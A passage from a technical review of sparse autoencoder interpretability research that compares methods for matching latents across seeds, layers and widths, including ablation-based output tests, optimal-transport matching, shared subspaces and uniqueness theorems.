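The error is 0 if the two ablations change the output identically, 1 if ablating the match does nothing, and 2 if the effects are equally large but perpendicular. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the effects is at most half as long as the first effect. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the strength would just pass. Any extra changes that the match causes also increase the error, because it measures the distance between the effects.

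Li fixed this bound before measuring three settings, each with a different combination of encoder, layer and width. In each setting he trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 4,000 photographs, changing only the seed. He sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched each one to a latent in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. He then scored the pairs on 500 held-out photographs.

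| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 (20%) | 1,338 (52%) | 2,016 (79%) |
| Pairs that pass the output test | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

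The pairs in the third row, which Li calls strong matches, have decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7. This is slightly looser than Paulo and Belrose's test for a shared latent. Every pair that passed was a strong match, so high cosines seem to be necessary, but they are not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches (41%) failed, compared with 21% for SigLIP and 11% for the half-width SAEs. The share of strong matches therefore overstates how many latents have a working counterpart, especially where agreement is already low.

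The results do not depend much on the exact bound. Doubling it to 0.5 raises the pass rate only from 12% to 16% at layer 6, and from 70% to 75% for the half-width SAEs. With a stricter bound of 0.1, the three rates are 8%, 34% and 61%, in the same order.

Pairs almost never pass by accident. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs matching a latent to one in these SAEs passed in any setting. In two settings, he also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. When he kept the real SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

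As another check, Li deliberately recreated the problem of the blue circles and blue squares. He copied each SAE and moved the encoder rows to different latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every sampled latent then had a match whose decoder cosine was exactly 1 but which fired on the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting. In a second copy, he reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what they contribute, and all 640 pairs passed.

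Chance baselines matter for direction-based scores too. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries on the same measure. It also checks decoder similarity against firing overlap and causal effects.

Some latents have a working counterpart in nearly every run and others in almost none. Among SigLIP latents, 33% passed with all four of the other SAEs, whereas about 3% would have if every latent had the same independent 41% chance of passing with each one. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the corresponding figures are 8% and 0.02%. Reappearance probabilities based on decoder cosines show the same unevenness.

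The large gap between the settings is harder to explain, because they differ in layer, width and encoder as well as in the number of active latents per patch. The pass rate rises as that number falls. A fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, helps a little. It had the full width of 6,144 at layer 11 of DINOv2, and 41% of its pairs passed. The pass rate was 70% with half that width, and 12% at layer 6 instead of layer 11. Li kept the penalty weight fixed throughout, so sparsity could also have varied with width and layer.

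The 12% figure may be a poor guide to the SAEs most researchers use. It comes from a dictionary in which 552 of 6,144 latents (9%) fire on each patch, compared with 0.4% in the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 times. Nobody has reported pass rates on the output test for a language model.

The test also doesn't show whether a matched latent keeps its meaning. Li tried to name latents after the kind of object they fire on, using hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the photographs. More than nine in ten sampled latents got no name in any setting, because no single kind of object accounted for at least half of their activity. This left too few named latents for a comparison.

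### Replacing one latent with several

A latent without a good one-to-one match could still be equivalent to several latents together in the other dictionary. For example, a "blue" latent in one dictionary might correspond to the combination of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" in another.

Li tested two kinds of replacement built from several latents. Greedy selection adds latents from the second SAE one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings the total closest to the original latent's contribution. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE, with a small penalty on large weights. He fitted both on one set of images and ran the output test on another.

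| Pairs that pass | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 pairs: single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| All 2,560 pairs: greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| All 2,560 pairs: ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Number of weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches: greedy selection | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak matches: ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |

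Neither method worked for more than a few of the weak matches, which are the pairs with a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or less. For most of them (1,953 of 2,048 at layer 6), greedy selection added no latents, because no latent in the second SAE brought the total closer to the original contribution.

This is evidence against most unmatched latents having merely been split. If the second dictionary had divided "blue" into three narrower latents, adding any of the three should have helped. But both methods can use only the codes that the second SAE computes, so the dictionary might contain directions that could rebuild the missing contribution but that its encoder never activates on the right patches. This possibility fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents share a subspace across seeds.

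### Predicting the result from the edited layer

The output test is slow because it reruns the later layers for every ablation. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took Li 1.08 seconds per pair on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Testing all 6,144 latents against one other dictionary would take almost two hours. A comparison at the edited layer took 0.01 seconds per pair.

This cheaper comparison applies the formula for the output error to the vectors that the two latents add at the edited layer. On one patch, the first latent adds $z\,d$ and its match adds $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the codes and $d$ and $d'$ are decoder directions of length 1. If $c = d \cdot d'$ is the decoder cosine, the squared distance between the two vectors is

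$$\lVert z'd' - z\,d \rVert^2 = z^2 + z'^2 - 2c\,zz'$$

Summing over all patches of all images and dividing by $\sum z^2$ gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum z'^2}{\sum z^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum zz'}{\sqrt{\sum z^2}\,\sqrt{\sum z'^2}}$$

The ratio $r$ compares the overall strength of the two latents' codes. The code cosine $\rho$ is 1 if the codes are exactly proportional across the patches, and 0 if the latents are never active together. The layer error is small only when $r$, $c$ and $\rho$ are all close to 1.

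Suppose the decoder cosine is 0.95 and the two latents are equally strong ($r = 1$). If the bound on layer error is 0.25, the pair fails with a code cosine of 0.80, which gives an error of $2 - 2(0.95)(0.80) = 0.48$, but passes with a code cosine of 0.95, which gives 0.195. The latents that add "blue" to circles and to squares have $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, so their error is 2 when they are equally strong.

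The formula also shows how lenient the usual cosine threshold is. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Keeping this below 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if its codes agree perfectly. For latents that rarely fire, the code cosine should be close to the code correlation, so at Lim and colleagues' median correlation of 0.90, a pair would need a decoder cosine of about 0.96 to pass.

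Li arrived at the same figure by fitting. His cosine rule, which he tuned on the development setting, predicts that a pair will pass if its decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine at least 0.71. His layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. Both rules predicted the output test well:

| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
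|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Output test against itself, on two halves of the images | 28 | 41 | 46 |

The last row counts the pairs for which the output test gave different results on the two halves of the images. The layer rule makes about as many errors, so a better rule could improve on it only slightly. Most of the cosine rule's errors were pairs that passed the output test after the rule had predicted failure. At layer 6, this happened for 53 of the 304 passing pairs. Two cosines with suitable thresholds are therefore a fair substitute for the output test, but a threshold of 0.7 is too low.

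Li added the layer rule after seeing the results of the output test, which would normally call for caution, but the rule kept its advantage on 500 new images and on a second sample of 128 latents from each SAE. On that second sample, the layer rule was wrong on 32 to 38 pairs per setting, compared with 58 to 63 for the cosine rule.

The layer rule's success also helps explain the low pass rate at layer 6 of DINOv2, where each edit goes through six more layers. Few pairs agreed at layer 6 but disagreed at the output, so the later layers do not often magnify small differences, and most failing pairs must already differ at layer 6.

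A small difference at the edited layer can still grow by the time it reaches the output. Li looked for clear cases, in which a pair's layer error and output error fell on opposite sides of 0.25 in both halves of two image sets. He found eight such pairs and tested them on 250 further images. For one pair, in the half-width setting, the errors reliably stayed on opposite sides of 0.25, at 0.178 for the layer and 0.451 for the output. In this setting, only the last of the encoder's twelve blocks and a final normalisation come after the edited layer. The error had already reached 0.408 before the normalisation, so the last block caused most of the growth. The difference was spread across the image, and leaving out the most affected photograph didn't change the result.

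In six of the eight pairs the opposite happened, and the later layers shrank a difference that had been too large at the edited layer. Such errors are harmless because the researcher only misses a usable match. The reverse error leads a researcher to trust an edit that has a different effect in the other dictionary. On the 500 new images, the layer rule made this error for 37 of the 7,680 pairs in the three settings. Li suggests screening pairs by layer error and using the output test only for edits whose final effect matters.

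### Matching latents by the contexts where they fire

The code cosine compares codes position by position, so two latents score no higher for firing on neighbouring words or on different examples of the same thing. Decoder cosines can be unreliable when the latents come from different layers, because a direction in one layer may not mean the same thing in another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing the kinds of context in which latents fire and ignoring decoder directions.

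The first step is to run the network on a large collection of text and record the 500 positions where a latent has its highest codes. Each position's weight is its code divided by the sum of the 500 codes, so the weights add up to 1 and represent the latent as a distribution over contexts. Multiplying all of a latent's codes by the same number leaves this distribution unchanged, which is useful because the scale of codes varies between layers.

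The contexts must then be represented in a common space. To match latents from layer B to latents from layer A, Cao and colleagues represent every position by its activation at layer A, including the positions selected by layer B's latents. They can do this because both layers process the same text, so each position has an activation at both layers.

The last step is to compute the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If we imagine each distribution as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. For contexts $x_p$ with weights $w_p$ and contexts $y_q$ with weights $v_q$, it is

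$$W = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \lVert x_p - y_q \rVert, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = v_q$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from $x_p$ to $y_q$. This is an optimal transport problem. Each latent's match is the latent in the other layer at the smallest distance. To save time, Cao and colleagues compute the distance only for a shortlist of latents whose average context is nearby.

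A one-dimensional example shows how the Wasserstein distance differs from comparing averages. Suppose one latent has three quarters of its weight at position 0 and a quarter at position 4, and another has all its weight at position 1. Both have an average position of 1. Turning the first into the second means moving three quarters of the weight by 1 and a quarter by 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5. The method can therefore distinguish a latent that fires on two separate kinds of text from one that fires on something in between.

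Cao and colleagues prove that sampling error cannot change a match if the best candidate is closer than the second-best by more than twice the largest error in any distance. The method will then find the latent with the nearest contexts, but that latent may not do the same job. If every square in the data were blue, a "blue" latent and a "square" latent could fire on the same inputs with the same strength. Their Wasserstein distance would be 0, although their decoder directions are perpendicular and ablating them would remove different information. Matching by directions has the opposite weakness, since it can pair latents that fire on different inputs.

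### Results across layers

Cao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with TopK SAEs they had trained themselves, and on Gemma 2 2B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each pair of layers they took 100 latents from the later layer and looked for matches in the earlier one. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, wrote a one-sentence caption for each latent from the text that activates it, and then judged from the captions whether the two latents were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches judged similar, averaged over five rounds of judging:

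| Layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Decoder distance is the straight-line distance between decoder directions after scaling each one by its latent's smallest positive code. Optimal transport has the highest score in every row, but its lead is small on GPT-2 and large on Gemma. One likely reason is that the SAEs decompose different parts of the two networks. The GPT-2 SAEs decompose the residual stream, a running total to which each block adds its output, so neighbouring layers share much of their activations. The Gemma SAEs decompose the outputs of individual feedforward blocks, where there is less reason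 to expect a direction to carry over from one layer to the next.

Most of the gain on Gemma seems to come from using contexts, and less from optimal transport. When Cao and colleagues described each latent by only its single strongest context, 37.6% of the matches between layers 12 and 13 were judged similar, almost twice the score for decoder cosine. Sixteen contexts did about as well as 500. Comparing only the average contexts gave 55.2% for the same layers, against 58.6% for the full method. The averages did better than the full method between layers 12 and 25 (39.6% against 33.6%) and slightly better between layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2.

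The judge's scores call for caution because they favour methods of this kind. The method picks latents whose most activating texts are alike, and the scores are based on captions written from each latent's most activating texts. A latent that fires in the same places as another but affects the network differently would therefore be picked as a match and score well.

Cao and colleagues replaced latents in the reconstruction with their matches from the other layer and measured how well the network predicted text, but this test did little to separate the methods. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the prediction loss was 2.74784 with optimal transport and marginally better, at 2.74774, with decoder cosine, even though the judge had accepted almost three times as many of the optimal-transport matches. Explained variance was also nearly the same. Replacing a small sample of latents may change too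 little for this test to detect bad matches, so it neither confirms nor refutes the judge's ranking.

Human raters gave more independent support. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma all 100 additions of two single digits, such as "3+5=", and recorded each latent's code at the equals sign. Plotting a latent's codes on a ten-by-ten grid shows what it responds to. For instance, a latent that detects a first digit of 5 is active in a single row. For each of 100 latents, each method picked the most similar other latent in the same layer, and ten volunteers rated the choices without knowing which method had made them. They rated optimal transport's choices substantially higher than those of the other matching methods. Like the judge, however, this test considers when latents fire rather than what they do.

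Matching each layer to the next and following the chain did not work much better than matching distant layers directly. From layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, chaining decoder-cosine matches lowered the share judged similar from 20.0% to 7.8%. Errors accumulate quickly. If each of the six steps were right 66% of the time and no error corrected another, only 8% of the chains would be right. On Gemma, chaining from layer 12 to layer 25 made little difference for decoder cosine and raised the score for decoder distance from 6.6% to 11.2%, still far below the 33.6% for optimal transport.

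None of these experiments compares SAEs that differ only in their seed. *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission, makes that comparison. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it covers cosine and optimal-transport matching and scores matches by their ablation effects and by substituting one latent for another, so it need not rely on captions.

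### When all the layers share a seed

Gemma Scope's shared seed also complicates the evidence on matching across layers. Paulo and Belrose raised this caveat about a 2024 result by Balagansky and colleagues, who aligned the latents of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2 by their decoder directions.

When SAEs of the same shape share a seed, latent 500, for example, starts with the same direction in every layer. If neighbouring layers have similar activations, training may move their copies of this latent to similar directions. The copies then match partly because the network preserves a feature between layers and partly because they started with the same direction, and a high cosine similarity between them doesn't distinguish the two causes.

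Cao and colleagues' Gemma results come from the same collection of SAEs. Their method never compares directions, so it cannot benefit from a shared starting direction as directly as decoder cosine can. But if the shared seed led SAEs in different layers to learn more similar latents, every method would find good matches more easily. Retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer would show how much of the agreement remains.

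## Latents without a match and the subspaces they share

A latent can lack a counterpart in another dictionary for several reasons. The other dictionary may be missing the feature that the latent captures, or the latent may reflect only training noise. The two dictionaries may also span the same subspace of activation space with different axes, so that no single latent matches. This last case matters most for translation, because two dictionaries that differ only in their axes could carry the same information.

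### One space with two sets of axes

Suppose dictionary A has three latents that point along the ordinary axes of a three-dimensional space, and dictionary B has three that point elsewhere:

$$u_1 = (1,0,0), \quad u_2 = (0,1,0), \quad u_3 = (0,0,1)$$

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

The directions in each dictionary have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so each dictionary spans the whole space. B's directions are A's directions rotated by 180° about the diagonal $(1,1,1)$. But each latent in A has cosines of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 with the latents in B, so a threshold of 0.7 makes all six latents orphans.

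We can still write A's first direction exactly in terms of B's:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}v_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}v_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}v_3$$

SAE codes are nonnegative, so B's decoder can add $v_3$ but cannot subtract it, as the minus sign requires. B's closest approximation to $u_1$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}v_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}v_2$, which leaves out one ninth of the squared length of $u_1$. Combinations of a few directions with nonnegative coefficients fill only a cone, and two dictionaries that span the same space can have different cones.

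Whether this difference matters depends on the data. If the activations lie along A's axes, A rebuilds each one perfectly with a single latent, while B needs two and still makes an error. But if the activations stay close to the diagonal, both dictionaries rebuild them perfectly with three active latents. The L1 penalty is also the same, because the codes in A and B add up to the same total. Both dictionaries then have the same training loss, so the seed could determine which one is learned.

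A wider dictionary can avoid the sign problem by including a latent that points along $-v_3$. Nelson and colleagues note that SAEs with nonnegative codes often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. With the extra latent, B can rebuild $u_1$ exactly, but it needs three active latents where A needs one.

### The region that unstable latents occupy

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared regions of this kind in GPT-2, using their 96 SAEs with different seeds. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents fill. If we collect the latents' decoder directions in a matrix, its singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank summarises these values in one number:

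$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank equals $n$ if the directions extend equally along $n$ axes and not at all along the others, and it falls if a few of those axes dominate. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The effective rank was about 81% of that (roughly 620) for stable latents, 65% (about 498) for latents with a reappearance probability of at most 0.05, and 59% (about 451) for those at 0.01 or below. Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size because a larger set would tend to fill more dimensions.

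They then tested whether different seeds share the region. They took the $r$ axes that best describe one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable latents lies in the span of those axes. Averaged over pairs of seeds, the first SAE's axes captured nearly as much as the second SAE's own best $r$ axes.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A random 498-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 65% of a direction's squared length, so large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. The activations of a trained network also vary much more in some directions than in others, which could lead all the SAEs to learn latents in the same subspace. Even if two dictionaries share a subspace of several hundred dimensions, the directions they contain within it can be almost entirely different.

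A second test avoids part of this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish one SAE's unstable latents from its other latents, using only the decoder directions. It worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, reached about 0.73 when "unstable" meant a latent that never reappeared. If unstable latents pointed in random directions, a classifier trained on one seed would not work on another. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable part of activation space, even if that part is large.

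### When sparse data determine the latents

We would expect autoencoders with no sparsity to agree on a subspace but not on its axes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that all the best linear autoencoders for the same data share one subspace, while the training procedure selects the axes within it. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) makes a related distinction for networks trained on prediction tasks. With enough capacity, the best solution determines the underlying features only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, and recovering individual features requires sparsity and a further condition on their directions.

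*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues apply to TopK SAEs. If at most $k$ features are active at a time, the theorem requires any $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

The case $k = 2$ shows why this makes the dictionary unique. Examples that combine features 1 and 2 fill out a plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 fill out another. A second dictionary that reconstructs all these examples with two latents at a time needs pairs of latents that span the same planes. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. Repeating this argument for every pair of features shows that the second dictionary must contain each original direction. For larger $k$, the planes become $k$-dimensional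 subspaces, whose intersections still isolate the individual features.

Features that share a low-dimensional subspace break this argument. If features 1, 2 and 3 all lie in one plane, the plane of features 1 and 2 is also the plane of features 1 and 3, so intersecting the two doesn't isolate the line along feature 1. More generally, if more than $r$ features share an $r$-dimensional subspace, any $r + 1$ of them are linearly dependent, and the guarantee fails when $2k \ge r + 1$.

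The exception is $k = 1$, where every activation shows one feature alone, so no intersections are needed. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly proves that SAEs recover the true features uniquely when they are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. SAEs on language models typically use dozens of active latents per token, which is far from this case.

The amount of data is also an obstacle, though a smaller one than suggested by the version that Song and colleagues use, which calls for $10^{24}$ examples. Hillar and Sommer show that $k + 1$ random examples of each combination are enough with probability one, or about 3 trillion examples for 16,384 latents with three active at a time. Most SAEs train on a few billion tokens or fewer, and with 64 active latents there are far more combinations than examples in any dataset. Hillar and Sommer also cite computer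 experiments where dictionary learning succeeded with less data than their theorems require, so these figures are upper limits on what is needed.

Nelson and colleagues weaken the condition on directions so that it covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data. They require the latents in any two observed codes, taken together, to be close to perpendicular. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree in both their directions and their codes if this condition holds, the combinations are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small. Their condition is easier to check on a trained SAE, but several features lying in one plane would still violate it whenever they appeared in the same pair of codes.

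### An artificial network with crowded features

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test the effect of shared subspaces. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1. They trained TopK SAEs with several different seeds on these activations.

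The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and their latents reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As a group, however, these latents had a lower effective rank than the others, and the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split when they changed the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active features.

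The experiment shows that crowded features are enough to make latents unstable, but a free choice of axes within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the instability. If four directions are spaced evenly around a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. So if the SAEs had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. The reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that many latents pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed in some of the generic features.

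The 20 features were also still present in the data, even though the SAEs had not isolated them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable latent and subtracted the contributions of all other latents. Each remainder should be close to one of the true features in the plane. They clustered the remainders and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres, which brought the directions noticeably closer to the true features. So it may still be possible to find the features when the uniqueness condition fails, although this is no longer guaranteed. The procedure is not yet practical, because it requires knowing how many features share the plane, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve explained variance.

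Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one concrete mechanism that can cause seed dependence, but say that their results do not prove it produces every unstable latent in real networks.

### Concepts that have no natural axes

Real networks may contain crowded subspaces because many concepts have more than one dimension. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperatures, years, colours and days of the week. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each of these concepts lie near a curved, low-dimensional shape, or manifold. For the days of the week, this shape is a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's output smoothly, so the network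 seems to use this geometry.

A loop can have many equally good sets of latents. For example, activations might be spread evenly around a circle in a plane, centred on the origin. Two latents cannot cover the circle, because their nonnegative sums fill less than half the plane. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can cover it, with at most two active at any point. If we turn all three by 60 degrees, the new set covers the circle equally well, with the same average L1 penalty. But each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match.

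The outcome changes if the dictionary has more latents for the circle. With seven evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane lies within 26 degrees of one of them, so the latents of two such dictionaries would match at a cosine of at least 0.90 whatever the rotation between them. A latent centred on Monday could match one centred halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The number of latents per concept can therefore affect the matching rate even when the dictionaries agree equally well on the concept itself.

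Real activations for the days of the week cluster around seven points, which makes training more likely to produce one latent per day. Bhalla and colleagues found latents selective for individual days. Concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, have fewer such clusters.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that together span it, or tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one part of it. On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, capture worked best with about four active latents and got worse with fewer or more. In Llama, SAEs of five types fell between capture and tiling. They spread each manifold over many more latents than it has dimensions, and these latents were partly redundant, even though every SAE explained more than 85% of the variance. For the manifold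 of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues say this helps explain why seeds disagree, since different sets of latents can represent the same manifold equally well. Their main experiments vary the SAE's type, width and sparsity rather than its seed, so this explanation is an inference from the geometry. They also found that decoder cosine failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperatures by concept, whereas statistics on which latents fire together separated the concepts clearly. A search for shared subspaces that uses only decoder directions could therefore miss some of them.

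### Orphans that seem to be missing features

Different axes do not explain some orphans. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They found four latents that respond to zinc-binding sites and one that responds to the amino acid histidine in a short sequence typical of kinases, a class of enzymes. They checked these interpretations against a database of known protein sites. The histidine latent detected 9 of the 23 such sequences in their data, and was 114 times as likely to fire on a histidine in this position as on histidines in general.

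All five latents were unstable, with average matched cosines of 0.21 to 0.41 across two other seeds. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether the other SAEs represented the same patterns with different axes in a shared subspace. On their measure of subspace stability, the five latents averaged 0.13, no higher than latents that had failed an interpretability test, while latents that simply identify an amino acid averaged 0.36. The five look like real patterns that the other SAEs missed, though the evidence is limited to five latents and one way of grouping them.

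One reason a dictionary might miss a feature is that it has too few latents. In an experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 80 latents for 800 true features. The average matched cosine between two runs was 0.60, compared with 0.77 when there were surplus latents. When some groups of features were more common than others, the common groups received more than their proportional share of the latents. A narrow dictionary is therefore most likely to omit rare features, and different seeds may omit different ones.

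Pure noise is the hardest explanation to confirm, because a latent that looks meaningless may only be hard to describe. Noise probably explains some unmatched latents, but the shared region that Gerasimov and colleagues found makes it unlikely to explain most of them.

### What a linear map between dictionaries shows

If single latents don't match, an obvious next step is to look for a linear map that rewrites each latent of one dictionary as a weighted sum of latents in the other. For decoder directions, such a map almost always exists. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the decoder matrices of two SAEs, with one column per latent. If the columns of $D'$ span the whole activation space, every column of $D$ is a weighted sum of them, so there is a matrix $T$ with

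$$D = D'T$$

This would be true even if $D'$ consisted of random directions, since 768 random directions span a 768-dimensional space with probability one. A perfect linear fit between two dictionaries is therefore no evidence that they contain the same features.

The map is informative if it is sparse, meaning that each latent can be rebuilt from only a few latents in the other dictionary. In the coloured-shape example, the "blue square" direction is a weighted sum of just "blue" and "square". In the three-dimensional example, however, all nine entries of $T$ are nonzero, and three are negative. In a large space, a few latents would rarely rebuild another well by chance. The best two of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would rebuild only about 4% of the squared length of another random direction.

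Even a sparse map $T$ between the two dictionaries' directions gives little information about when the latents are active. If the first SAE reconstructs an activation as $D f(x)$, ignoring the offset, that reconstruction also equals $D'\,T f(x)$. The entries of $T f(x)$ are therefore valid coefficients for the second dictionary, but the second SAE may compute different ones. Two sets of coefficients give the same reconstruction whenever $D'$ sends their difference to zero. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, these differences form a space of at least 15,616 dimensions. Requiring the coefficients to be nonnegative and sparse rules out most of the alternatives, but not necessarily all.

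*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directions and codes can vary independently even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. It also shows that if the rest of the network were linear, the similarity between two latents' ablation effects would equal the cosine between their codes times the cosine between their directions after the network transforms them. A map of directions gives information about only the second factor.

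To compare whole dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues use a form of optimal transport that can take the codes into account. Each latent's weight is its average squared code divided by the total for its dictionary. The method distributes this weight among the latents of the other dictionary, with a lower transport cost where the codes agree. Each latent must receive an amount equal to its own weight, so one latent cannot serve as the counterpart of many. If a broad latent splits into several narrow ones that reproduce its codes on different inputs, and there are no other competing matches, each narrow latent receives exactly its share of the broad latent's weight. A transport plan always exists, just as $T$ does, but its cost measures how well the codes correspond.

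Measurements on trained SAEs confirm that similar directions do not guarantee similar codes. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of width 4,096 with 40 active latents per input, matched them across seeds by decoder cosine, and compared which latents were active. The overlap in the table is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either:

| SAE type | Pythia 160M: mean cosine | Pythia 160M: overlap | DINOv2: mean cosine | DINOv2: overlap |
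|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| TopK with negative codes allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| The same, trained toward perpendicular directions | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia, the overlap is 0.40, so only about 23 of the 40 active latents correspond on a typical input, even though the mean cosine is 0.81. Imprecise encoders do not seem to be the main cause of the mismatch, because the overlap fell to 0.35 when Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries but computed the codes with a more careful step-by-step search.

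Allowing negative codes raised the overlap on Pythia to 0.63, or about 31 of 40 latents. We would expect this increase if the sign problem in the three-dimensional example were common, although negative codes also let one latent replace two opposite ones. On DINOv2, negative codes barely changed the overlap. In Li's ablation tests on vision models, even weighted sums of all the codes in a second SAE rarely reproduced the effect of a latent without a good match, which also suggests that the codes are the harder part to translate.

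## Stitching dictionaries of different widths together

Two dictionaries of different widths cannot match one to one, because the wider one has more latents. The extra latents might capture features that the narrower dictionary misses or describe the same features in finer detail. Stitching latents from one dictionary into the other is a way to distinguish these cases.

### Stitching whole networks

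The idea began with whole networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether image classifiers with different parameters capture the same visual information. They took the first layers of one classifier, $\phi$, and the last layers of another, $\psi'$, and joined them with a linear stitching layer $E$:

$$\psi' \circ E \circ \phi$$

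They trained only $E$. If the hybrid classifies images about as well as the original network, the two sets of first layers carry equivalent information for that task.

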